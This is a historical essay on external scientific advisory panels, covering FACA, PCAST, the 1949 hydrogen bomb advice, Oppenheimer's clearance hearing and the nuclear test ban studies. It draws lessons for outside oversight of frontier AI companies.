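# What the history of external scientific advisory panels implies for overseeing frontier AI

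## What an advisory panel is, and how its influence can be shown

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts from outside an organisation who advise it but cannot decide for it. American governments have used such panels since the 1940s for questions that officials could not settle alone, from new weapons to the safety of pesticides. Governments and AI companies now ask outside experts to judge the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them. A panel's sponsor is whoever commissions its advice. The sponsor usually pays for the advice and often has a plan it wants to carry out. The question is whether experts with no power to decide can restrain a government or company that wants to go ahead.

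A regulator can forbid a product or fine its maker, but an advisory panel cannot issue orders or impose penalties if its sponsor ignores it. An auditor checks conduct against an existing standard, whereas a panel often has to work out what a sensible standard would be. An internal safety team may know a system better than any outsider, but its members work for the managers whose plans they examine. Panel members usually have other jobs to go back to, which makes it easier for them to be blunt.

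Sponsors have a good reason to ask outsiders anyway. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued that large bureaucracies deceive themselves. Each layer of officials can delete something from a report and few can add anything worthwhile, so the leader chooses from options that subordinates have already narrowed. Advisers whose careers do not depend on how the leader takes their advice can bypass that filter. On this account, advisers mostly supply criticism and analysis, since the leader's staff already supply plenty of facts.

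### What differs from panel to panel

Six arrangements greatly affect whether a panel can play that role: who appoints and dismisses the members, who pays, who sets the questions, what access the members get, whether they need security clearance, and who may publish the findings. Independence means freedom from the sponsor in membership, money, choice of questions and publication, and few panels are independent in all four.

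The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is an advisory panel of scientists, engineers and executives that the first President Bush created in 1990. According to *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a Rice University study that drew on 19 interviews with former members, the president appoints the members and can ask any of them to leave at any time. The president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs the council and approves its topics. These rules make the council formally dependent on the president, but only 12 members left mid-term between 1990 and the end of President Trump's first-term council, most of them for other senior posts. Advisers may still be aware that they can be dismissed, even if the power can go unused for decades.

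The federal government pays for nearly all of PCAST's work. This gives the White House influence over the council, but it also means the council doesn't have to raise money from people with a stake in its advice. When the budget ran short under President Clinton, one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology himself.

Appointment probably matters most. Primack and von Hippel observed that officials tend to choose advisers whose politics resemble their own. They cited Anne Cahn's 1971 study of missile defence, which found that, with very few exceptions, the only presidential science advisers who favoured deployment also advised the Defense Department, and the only members of Pentagon panels who opposed it also advised the president. Who had asked for the advice was therefore a good predictor of what it would be, perhaps because each sponsor picked people who already agreed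 with it, or perhaps because service changed the advisers' minds.

The worst outcome is capture, in which a panel comes to serve the interest it should be examining, or a sponsor picks members for the answer they will give. Two National Academy of Sciences committees on pesticides in the early 1960s show how this can happen without anyone ordering it. Primack and von Hippel recount that several members had close ties to the Agriculture Department and to pesticide makers, and that the committees left anything without unanimous approval out of their reports. This rule did as much damage as the membership, because one pesticide enthusiast could strike out any criticism. The wildlife committee gave two pages to the harm that agricultural pest control did to wildlife, at a time when farming used an estimated 3 billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year.

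Access covers which documents, data and systems the experts may see and which staff they may question. In military and intelligence matters, it depends on security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. The government can withdraw that permission, so it can cut off one adviser's access while leaving the panel in place. Members of President Obama's PCAST received clearances and held some meetings in secure rooms.

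The sponsor often decides whether to publish, too. George H. W. Bush's advisory council wrote seven reports for him, and the public saw none of them until a group of publishers sued. All seven came out in December 1992, a month before he left office.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

That lawsuit relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA. Congress passed it because advisory committees had multiplied and followed no consistent rules. The act covers most groups that a president or federal agency sets up or manages to get advice, provided at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce. The Congressional Research Service counted 1,021 such committees in the 2023 fiscal year (*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). Federal officials, not the committees, make the final decisions. Each committee must file a charter that defines its mission, and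 its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does more to let the public observe a panel than to make the panel independent of its sponsor. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the public may attend meetings, file statements and inspect the committee's papers, including drafts. But the sponsor controls when a committee meets through a designated federal official, who must call or approve each meeting and can adjourn it in the public interest. The official also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees.

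Secrecy narrows the act a good deal. The U.S. Code exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) or the Federal Reserve. It also exempts those that advise the Director of National Intelligence, if the director finds that national security prevents them from complying. The director's office once had seven outside committees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory Committees Identified*. An arms-control group tested the CIA exemption by suing for the records of a commission that had closed its meetings to protect sensitive information. It lost: as Courthouse News reported, Judge Ginsburg held the commission exempt because the CIA had "utilized" it. (A different court did apply the act to a federal commission on AI.)

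Even a committee covered by FACA can do much of its work in private. The agency head can close a session by giving written reasons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the accepted grounds include trade secrets and commercial information. The act doesn't cover subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, and PCAST does much of its drafting in them. PCAST's use of closed meetings has varied widely between presidents. It held 11 closed plenary meetings in three years under the first President Bush and one in the next 16 years, then closed part of each of its 46 meetings under Obama.

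Since 2025, the larger question has been whether the committees will survive. In February of that year, President Trump ordered agencies to disband unnecessary ones. Bloomberg Law, in *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, counted about 160 terminations in the fiscal year ending September 2025, or about 15 per cent of all committees, compared with a yearly average of 39 since 1997. In almost a third of the cases, the responsible agency had recommended keeping the committee. A *Nature* analysis, republished in Scientific American as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found that the Department of Health and Human Services closed 77 committees in 2025, compared with two in fiscal year 2024. The department held 91 open committee meetings, down from an average of 255 over the previous decade.

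The White House told NPR that the dissolved committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" (*The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, Michigan Public, 2026). Some probably were. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health and criticises the cuts, grants that panels can outlive their purpose. But that does not explain why so many were dissolved against the advice of the agencies that used them. The system still exists on a smaller scale. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted more than 750 committees in mid-2026.

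Replacing a panel's members may do more harm than closing it, because the panel keeps its name and authority. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, and chose their replacements. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken FACA's balance rule. Murphy blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new committee's votes, Nate Raymond of Reuters (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The administration appealed only the block on the appointees. FACA gave the court grounds to stop the remade panel, but by early October the committee had not met since the ruling, so the government had no working vaccine panel.

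### A test of influence

Influence here means a change in a decision that records or testimony trace at least partly to the advice. Showing it takes four steps:

1. Establish the decision-maker's position before the advice.
2. Establish what the advice was.
3. Establish what the decision-maker then did.
4. Find evidence that links the advice to the decision, such as a memo, minutes or testimony.

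A company's decision can match its advisory panel's advice even if the panel had no influence on it. In a hypothetical case, an AI company plans to release a model in March. In January its engineers find a fault that will take until June to repair, and the chief executive moves the release to June without announcing it. In February the advisory panel, which doesn't know about the fault, recommends waiting until June. The company then announces the delay and publicly thanks the panel. Only someone who had seen the January records could tell that the panel's advice hadn't affected the decision.

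The test can also miss real influence. An official may drop a plan because he expects the panel to object, which leaves no advice to cite. Secrecy hides other cases. A count of proven cases is therefore likely to be too low, especially for panels that work in private.

A 1963 report on pesticides comes close to passing all four steps. *The New Yorker* had published Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* the year before, and the physicist Richard Garwin handed out copies at a meeting of the President's Science Advisory Committee, PCAST's forerunner. The committee formed a panel, which worked for eight months. From the start, Agriculture Department officials treated pesticide use as all or nothing and refused to discuss the drawbacks of particular chemicals. While the panel was still meeting, the department went ahead on schedule and sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a persistent pesticide more toxic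 than DDT, despite the panel's vigorous objections.

In its report, the panel urged the government to control insects rather than try to eradicate them, and to work towards eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. President Kennedy released the report on May 15, 1963, with a note that he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations. That note is unusually good evidence for the fourth step. Primack and von Hippel credit the report and a broader one two years later with starting to turn federal policy away from mass spraying.

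The first step is the weak one, because Kennedy had voiced concern about pesticides before the panel began. The report therefore changed his government's policy more clearly than it changed his mind. Commercial misuse of persistent pesticides also continued until environmental groups had campaigned for another decade. Still, the same experts failed to stop the spraying of one city when they argued with the department, but changed national policy when they had the support of the president, who could give the department orders.

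Most evidence is weaker than this. The mathematician Juan Meza told NPR, in the report that Michigan Public carried, that a committee he served on had advised Energy Department leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and that they had reluctantly complied. Their reluctance suggests that they had wanted something else, which the first step requires. But the account relies on one member's memory, and advisers have good reason to remember the times their advice was followed.

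### Advising and legitimizing

A panel can be very useful to its sponsor without changing anything. Primack and von Hippel distinguish advising, which informs a decision, from legitimizing, which protects a decision from attack. They wrote that advisers in the legitimizing role serve insecure officials as "high priests" whose blessing is supposed to make a policy immune to criticism. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said that with the National Academy of Sciences behind him he could face congressional hearings more confidently, because nobody could claim that his department had consulted the wrong people. Officials have also used panels to postpone a decision or to justify a reversal. Some have claimed support that a panel never gave, as Nixon administration officials did when they misquoted their advisers on missile defence.

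From outside, legitimizing a policy looks much like influencing it, since both can involve a report, a grateful sponsor and a decision that fits the report. The first step of the test distinguishes them, because when a panel legitimizes a policy, the sponsor has settled on it before the experts meet.

Many panels both give substantive advice and lend their sponsors visible support. *Public advocates, private advisors* concludes that PCAST has done both for presidents, in proportions that shifted with the administration. The study treats private deliberation as a sign of the substantive role, because members speak more candidly in private. This is in tension with FACA, which is based on the idea that public scrutiny keeps advisers honest. A closed panel may well have more influence than an open one, but outsiders will find that influence harder to prove, and will find it harder to notice if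 the panel is merely endorsing what the sponsor wanted.

Even ignored advice can have some value if people can read it, because somebody with more power may take it up later. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired NASA's astrophysics committee before the agency disbanded it, said NASA had sometimes not listened, but members thought it important to put their view on record.

### Can experts police themselves?

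In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue from three cases that, even if outside advisers are easy to ignore or to use, it is never enough to trust the scientists who build a technology to restrain themselves instead.

Their first case is the early nuclear weapons complex. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused, so he proposed that journals hold back sensitive papers, but there was no way to enforce this. Soviet physicists noticed that fewer fission papers were appearing and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war, scientists lobbied successfully for civilian control of atomic energy, but the FBI and a congressional committee then pursued several of them as suspected communists. The historians write that the classification system "became a cudgel with which to silence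 critics". Officials often denied the scientists' lawyers relevant information on grounds of national security.

Oversight worked better in biotechnology. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced proposals that shaped the federal guidelines of June 1976. Aidinoff and Kaiser emphasize the local regulation that followed, while others often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. On the evening the guidelines appeared, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council passed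 an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines and added regular laboratory inspections.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the polygraph, or lie detector, as an example of a technology that escaped regulation. Judges, with scientists' support, largely kept polygraph results out of court, but employers went on using the machine. A 1983 congressional study estimated that they gave more than a million tests a year. The essay leaves out that in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from the practice. This broadly fits the larger argument, because scientific doubts about the polygraph had an effect where a judge or a legislature acted on them.

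These cases support the claim that self-policing falls short. Expert advice can still be useful, since the Asilomar proposals became the core of federal rules. But Szilard and Berg were trying to restrain their own field, so the closer parallel in AI is a company's own researchers rather than an advisory panel.

The obvious objection to applying this history to AI is that private firms develop it. The US government held a monopoly on the material for nuclear weapons, and the federal guidelines of 1976 bound biologists because the National Institutes of Health paid for their work. An AI company owns its models and can treat what it knows about them as a trade secret. If it appoints its own panel, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not apply, so the law does not require a charter, a balance of views or open meetings.

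This is a serious objection to expecting a company's panel to work as a president's science advisers did. It is a weaker objection to Aidinoff and Kaiser's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, which includes an example from the private sector. A federal standards agency tested nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms and found that almost all had large demographic disparities. False matches were a hundred times more common for images of Black men from West Africa than for white men from Eastern Europe. The essay reports that American police forces could still buy such systems from private vendors because no regulation prevented it. When a company sponsors a panel, it is free to ignore the advice and also stands to profit from going ahead.

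## The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949 and Oppenheimer's clearance

Few advisory panels have been better placed than the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons work after the Second World War. The 1946 law that created the commission also created the committee. The president appointed its nine members, most of whom had led wartime weapons research, and their clearances gave them access to the commission's secrets. The chairman, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. But the members could not publish what they wrote, and they reported to the five commissioners, not to the president.

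In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. One commissioner, Admiral Lewis Strauss, responded by calling for "a quantum jump", an effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", on the scale of the wartime bomb project. A hydrogen bomb would get its energy from fusing light nuclei, rather than splitting heavy ones as an atomic bomb does, and might be a thousand times as powerful. Los Alamos had studied the idea since 1943 but had hardly worked on it since 1947. The commission asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out programme, whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs.

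### The report of October 30, 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The eight heard from the physicist Hans Bethe, the diplomat George Kennan, the commission's intelligence staff and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the weapon's chief value would be "psychological".

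*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) uses diaries and minutes to trace how opinions moved over the weekend. On Saturday the physicist Enrico Fermi thought the country had to explore the bomb, and the physicist I. I. Rabi expected a decision to go ahead whatever the committee wrote. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written in a letter that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. James Conant, the president of Harvard, opposed it outright on moral grounds. By Sunday all eight were against a crash programme. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed that without Conant they might well have favoured the bomb.

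The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its report by asking for more nuclear weapons. It wanted more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, a new reactor, and studies of how to produce more fissionable material. It also strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel at its core.

The technical part explained why no member would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super. The plan was to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with some tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. Theory could not settle whether this would work, and experiments short of a full test would not help much. Even so, the members put the chance of building the weapon within five years at better than even. They also warned that its power had no natural upper limit. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would increase the energy and the radioactive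 products in proportion. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one delivered by ship could be larger still.

The members thought the bomb would probably work, so their case against it had to rest on more than physics. All eight agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort then, and that the government should declassify enough information for the president to explain the policy publicly. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon and gave their reasons in two annexes.

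Conant wrote the majority annex, which Oppenheimer, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley also signed. They wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop a super bomb, and wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union used it, the existing stock of American atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reply.

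In their minority annex, Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal left more room to change course than the majority's. They proposed that the president say it was wrong to start the programme and invite other nations to pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

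Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group explained in the report why America would or would not need the bomb if the Soviets had it. The members also didn't explain why they had accepted slow work on the weapon since 1947 but opposed it once others demanded speed. The committee wasn't quite unanimous, since Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer in mid-October that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

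The members held their position in December, and DuBridge, the president of Caltech, supplied some of the missing military argument. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy destroys 100 times the area. But he reckoned that about thirty atomic bombs would do as much damage as one Super to any realistic target. Each Super would use as much fissionable material as four atomic bombs, plus tritium from reactors that could otherwise supply material for four more. After allowing for extra time and effort, he estimated that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area for the same resources.

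### How the advice reached Truman

The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon at that time, according to the memorandum Lilienthal sent to President Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed. The memorandum reported the committee's advice fairly, including its six-to-two split.

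By then Truman had heard the other side. Strauss had sent his October proposal to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to the president before the committee met. After the meeting, the committee's members went home, a decision Rabi later regretted, while the bomb's supporters kept writing to the White House. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, argued that giving up the bomb without inspection was foolish. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument by asking how burning 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon.

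Truman gave the question to a special committee of three officials. Lilienthal opposed the bomb, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson favoured it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had the deciding vote. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. According to an aide, he asked, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Oppenheimer then apparently dropped his plan to appeal to Truman directly.

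Secrecy hurt the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. After a newspaper reported the debate in November, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. Senators, and scientists who did not advise the government, could still press for the weapon, and several did. On January 13, 1950, the Joint Chiefs produced a fuller paper, which Truman said "made a lot of sense". Johnson had sent it to him without going through the other two members of the special committee, according to an account on Oxford University Press's blog.

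On January 31 the three officials met for an hour and a half, then walked to the White House for a meeting with Truman that Lilienthal timed at seven minutes. Lilienthal argued for a complete review of military policy but signed the recommendation to go ahead. In the Oxford account, Truman had already made up his mind and asked them, "What the hell are we waiting for?" In a better-known version, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and decided to proceed when everyone said yes.

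In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He also ordered the commission to release no further official information without his approval. When Lilienthal told the advisers about the decision that afternoon, the meeting was "like a funeral party".

R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department official who drafted the special committee's report, insisted in the Foreign Service Journal (1969) that the proper officials had made the decision in an orderly way and that people had exaggerated the effect of the lobbying. Galison and Bernstein broadly agree that lobbying alone did not settle the matter. They consider the outcome virtually inevitable given Truman's own leanings, his concern about Congress and public opinion, and his trust in Acheson.

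The committee failed to change the main decision. It may have helped limit the first step, since the special committee recommended testing whether the bomb was feasible and warned that rushing into mass production would damage the atomic bomb programme. But Acheson dropped an explicit recommendation to defer production when Johnson objected, and the limit did not last long. The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Arneson recalled that the State Department had known about Fuchs since January 27, though Galison and Bernstein find considerable evidence that the three officials did not know before the decision. On March 10 Truman secretly ordered preparations for production. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that this order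 removed any doubt about what the January decision had meant.

### The 1951 design and the case for waiting

The committee's technical doubts looked sound for more than a year. The physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent advocate, could not make the original design work on paper. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that burning deuterium would lose energy too quickly to sustain itself. According to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it was "still impossible to say" that August whether any such weapon was feasible. Dean told Congress in November that making one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

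Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way around the problem. The old design relied on heating the fusion fuel, while the new one used X-rays from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel before it burned. Nuclei collide more often in dense fuel, so it can release enough energy to keep burning before it flies apart. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer "warmly supported" the approach at a meeting in Princeton that June. Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet". On November 1, 1952, the United States tested a device that exploded with the force of 10 million tons of TNT.

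The 1949 report's forecast of a better than even chance of the weapon within five years was therefore good. A panel that Oppenheimer chaired at the end of 1950 did worse, because only a few months before the breakthrough it judged the weapon unlikely within five years. The new design also did not answer the moral objection, and it made the bomb more practical, which the committee had feared.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York used the two countries' test records to argue that the committee had been basically correct. York had been the first director of Livermore, the second weapons laboratory, which Teller had campaigned for, so he was not hostile to weapons work. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 used fusion fuel but yielded about 400 kilotons, less than a pure fission bomb the United States had exploded the previous November. The Soviets did not test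 a true superbomb, comparable to the American design, until November 1955. York estimated that if the United States had waited for the 1953 test before starting, it could have had its own superbomb at about the same time as the Soviets. Its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime, he argued, and there would have been at least a small chance of avoiding the new weapons altogether.

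Unlike Truman, York knew the Soviet timetable. Los Alamos had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1952, three years later than it came, so officials had good reason to distrust reassuring estimates. York's schedule also depends on American physicists finding the Teller-Ulam design quickly after a late start. Work on the booster would have continued and might have led them to it, but nobody can be sure.

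The hope of mutual restraint looks weaker still. Arneson argued in his paper for the special committee that Moscow would reject any ban with inspections, and that a ban without them would give too little assurance. Andrei Sakharov, a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead. York therefore makes a stronger case that the United States could safely have waited than that waiting would have stopped the arms race. His argument also fits Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge better than the majority's unconditional one, because it depends on the United States responding to a Soviet test.

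### The security hearing of 1954

Supporters of the bomb had long seen the advisers' reluctance as obstruction. The director of Los Alamos complained in 1950 that Oppenheimer stayed "neutral" when the laboratory needed help recruiting physicists. In 1951 Strauss told Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme, and compared him in a draft memorandum to "a commander who did not want to fight". In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets while the commission, which Strauss now chaired, investigated.

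That December the commission's general manager sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Most of them were about his communist friends and relatives, and his false statements to wartime security officers about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviets. But the list also included charges that he had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, kept opposing it after Truman's decision, and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

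A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, had access to files that the defence could not see. He used the committee's secret 1949 report to the commission as evidence against Oppenheimer, questioning him closely on its wording in exchanges that Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprinted. Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb read out the sentence in the majority annex about never producing the bomb, and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. Robb also challenged his claim that the committee had shown a "surprising unanimity".

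The board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. It found Oppenheimer loyal, but the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and faulted his lack of enthusiasm for the programme. On June 29 the commissioners upheld the result by four to one, with only Smyth, who had opposed the bomb in 1949, dissenting. The commission's majority relied on Oppenheimer's associations and what it called defects of character, and said he had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb. His unwelcome advice was among the charges and influenced the board, but the commission's majority did not base the final ruling on it.

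Oppenheimer had left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and was now a consultant, on a contract due to expire on June 30, the day after the commission voted to revoke his clearance. As Rabi told the board, the commission could have stopped hearing from him by not calling him. Revoking his clearance also marked him publicly as a security risk and made it very hard for any other agency to consult him on secret work. It spared officials from having to rebut his views on weapons, too.

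On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but did not rule on whether he should have kept the clearance.

### Effects on later advisers

Some people expected the case to frighten scientists out of giving honest advice. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, told the board that the charges could look like putting a man on trial for his opinions. Strauss had seen some use in caution among physicists. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, Strauss told the FBI's director that the confession would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly".

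There is much less evidence that advisers actually held back. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, wrote in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) that the revocation had further divided scientists, but he also described them as increasingly involved in national policy. The case did not drive Oppenheimer's allies out of government. Rabi and Bethe both testified for him and went on to advise Eisenhower, including on a nuclear test ban.

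The number of advisers does not show whether they became less candid. Evidence of that would have to come from drafts that grew milder, or from testimony by people who had softened their advice or declined to serve. Opposing the bomb had professional consequences even before 1954. Conant lost his bid for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950, and Wendell Latimer, a chemist who supported the weapon, later told the FBI that he had helped defeat him, though he also gave Conant's closeness to Oppenheimer as a reason. After Robb's cross-examination, an adviser had good reason to avoid a word like "never" in a written report, but a cautious report is not enough to establish that its author wrote it that way out of fear.

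## Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisers and the nuclear test ban

In 1949 the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had to rely on the Atomic Energy Commission to carry their views to the president. In 1957 President Eisenhower placed a committee of scientists in the White House. One of its first major questions was whether the United States should stop testing nuclear weapons.

The committee had a predecessor, a Science Advisory Committee that had sat in the Office of Defense Mobilization, a planning agency, since 1951. Truman never asked for its advice. Eisenhower met its members in March 1954, and the meeting led to a 42-man study of surprise attack under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, credits that study's intelligence panel with originating the U-2 spy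 plane and the first American photographic satellites.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably also carry a warhead very far, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Eisenhower called in the committee on October 15. Its chairman was I. I. Rabi, who had signed the minority annex against the hydrogen bomb. Rabi told Eisenhower that many of the policy questions he faced had a scientific side and that he needed a science adviser. Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower announced Killian's appointment on November 7, and the old committee moved into the White House that month as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

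Eisenhower was also choosing between two camps of scientists. Edward Teller wanted a rapid build-up of thermonuclear weapons, while Rabi thought the United States was still ahead overall and should spend more on basic research and education. The historian Zuoyue Wang describes the appointments as a conscious decision to side with Rabi (Wang (2007), in *Living in the shadow of Sputnik*).

PSAC's 18 members met for two days a month and kept their jobs in universities and industry. About a dozen panels of 10 to 15 experts each did the detailed work, and usually only one or two of a panel's experts belonged to PSAC. The members had high-level security clearances, and some panels needed special clearances for space and intelligence. The science adviser worked full time, chaired the committee and shared a small professional staff with it, according to the Eisenhower Library. He could also take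 a panel's findings straight to the president. *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, describes Killian presenting a study of missile defences to Eisenhower, with Defense Department officials there at Killian's request.

Most of the advice was secret, and the secrecy could hide the committee from officials who needed it. In 1969 Garwin complained to his colleagues that Chester Cooper, who had worked on Vietnam for the White House, had not known that PSAC existed. Cooper had worked in the same building, and three PSAC panels were studying the war at the time.

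### The 1958 panel and the Geneva experts

Eisenhower had wanted to stop nuclear tests for years. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and that May he told the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes him as nevertheless reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, Strauss, held that only continued testing would keep the United States ahead.

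Rabi made a military case to Eisenhower for stopping nuclear tests on October 29, 1957. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, records the exchange. American scientists believed that Soviet warheads had a flaw that could make one go off early and weakly if there was a nuclear explosion several miles away. More tests would probably show the Soviets how to correct it. Rabi said that testing would improve American weapons too, but that the Soviets would catch up. Strauss questioned the assumptions and said the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Eisenhower thought that stopping would be a "complete, sudden reversal" of policy, and told the rival scientists to meet and see whether they could agree. Rabi then said that his group was only asking for a study.

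In January 1958 a PSAC panel proposed studying what each country would lose from a ban and whether anyone could verify one. The National Security Council assigned the study to a group under Hans Bethe, a PSAC member. The other members, listed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, came from both weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, so the institutions most hostile to a ban helped judge it.

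Bethe's group reported to the National Security Council on March 28. It found that a practical system could identify nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union and China, except for some small ones underground. The system would need about 70 observation stations in the two countries, immediate access for mobile inspectors, and some rights to fly overhead. Setting it up would take about two years.

Underground tests were hard to identify because their shocks resemble those of earthquakes. The two countries had some 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a size that is still classified. With about 45 well-placed seismic stations, experts could identify 88 per cent of these as earthquakes. That left about 300 a year that might be bombs, and someone would have to visit each site to find out. In an appendix, *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe had already warned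 that testing underground might be the most effective way to hide a violation.

The group made no recommendation. The *Summary of Print Volume III* of *Foreign Relations of the United States* describes the group as supporting a suspension of tests, but the members wrote that they had not agreed on whether a suspension would help or hurt the United States militarily.

PSAC went further two weeks later. In the meantime, the Soviet Union had announced that it was halting its own tests, and Eisenhower had responded by offering to work with it on the technical problems of control (Foreign Relations of the United States' *Editorial Note*). PSAC met at an air base in Puerto Rico from April 8 to 10 and concluded, with one member dissenting, that a ban would preserve an American technical lead for at least several years. It wanted an agreement as soon as possible after that summer's test series, Hardtack.

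The two groups had the same evidence. Bethe's report predicted that if testing continued indefinitely, each country would end up with comparable weapons. The mixed panel could not agree on what this meant for policy, while PSAC, which had no members speaking for the weapons laboratories or the armed services, came close to agreement. PSAC's conclusion depended on weighing risks as well as on physics, and its membership probably affected the result.

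Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva that July and August for the Conference of Experts. James Fisk, a PSAC member from Bell Laboratories, led the American delegation. The experts agreed that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

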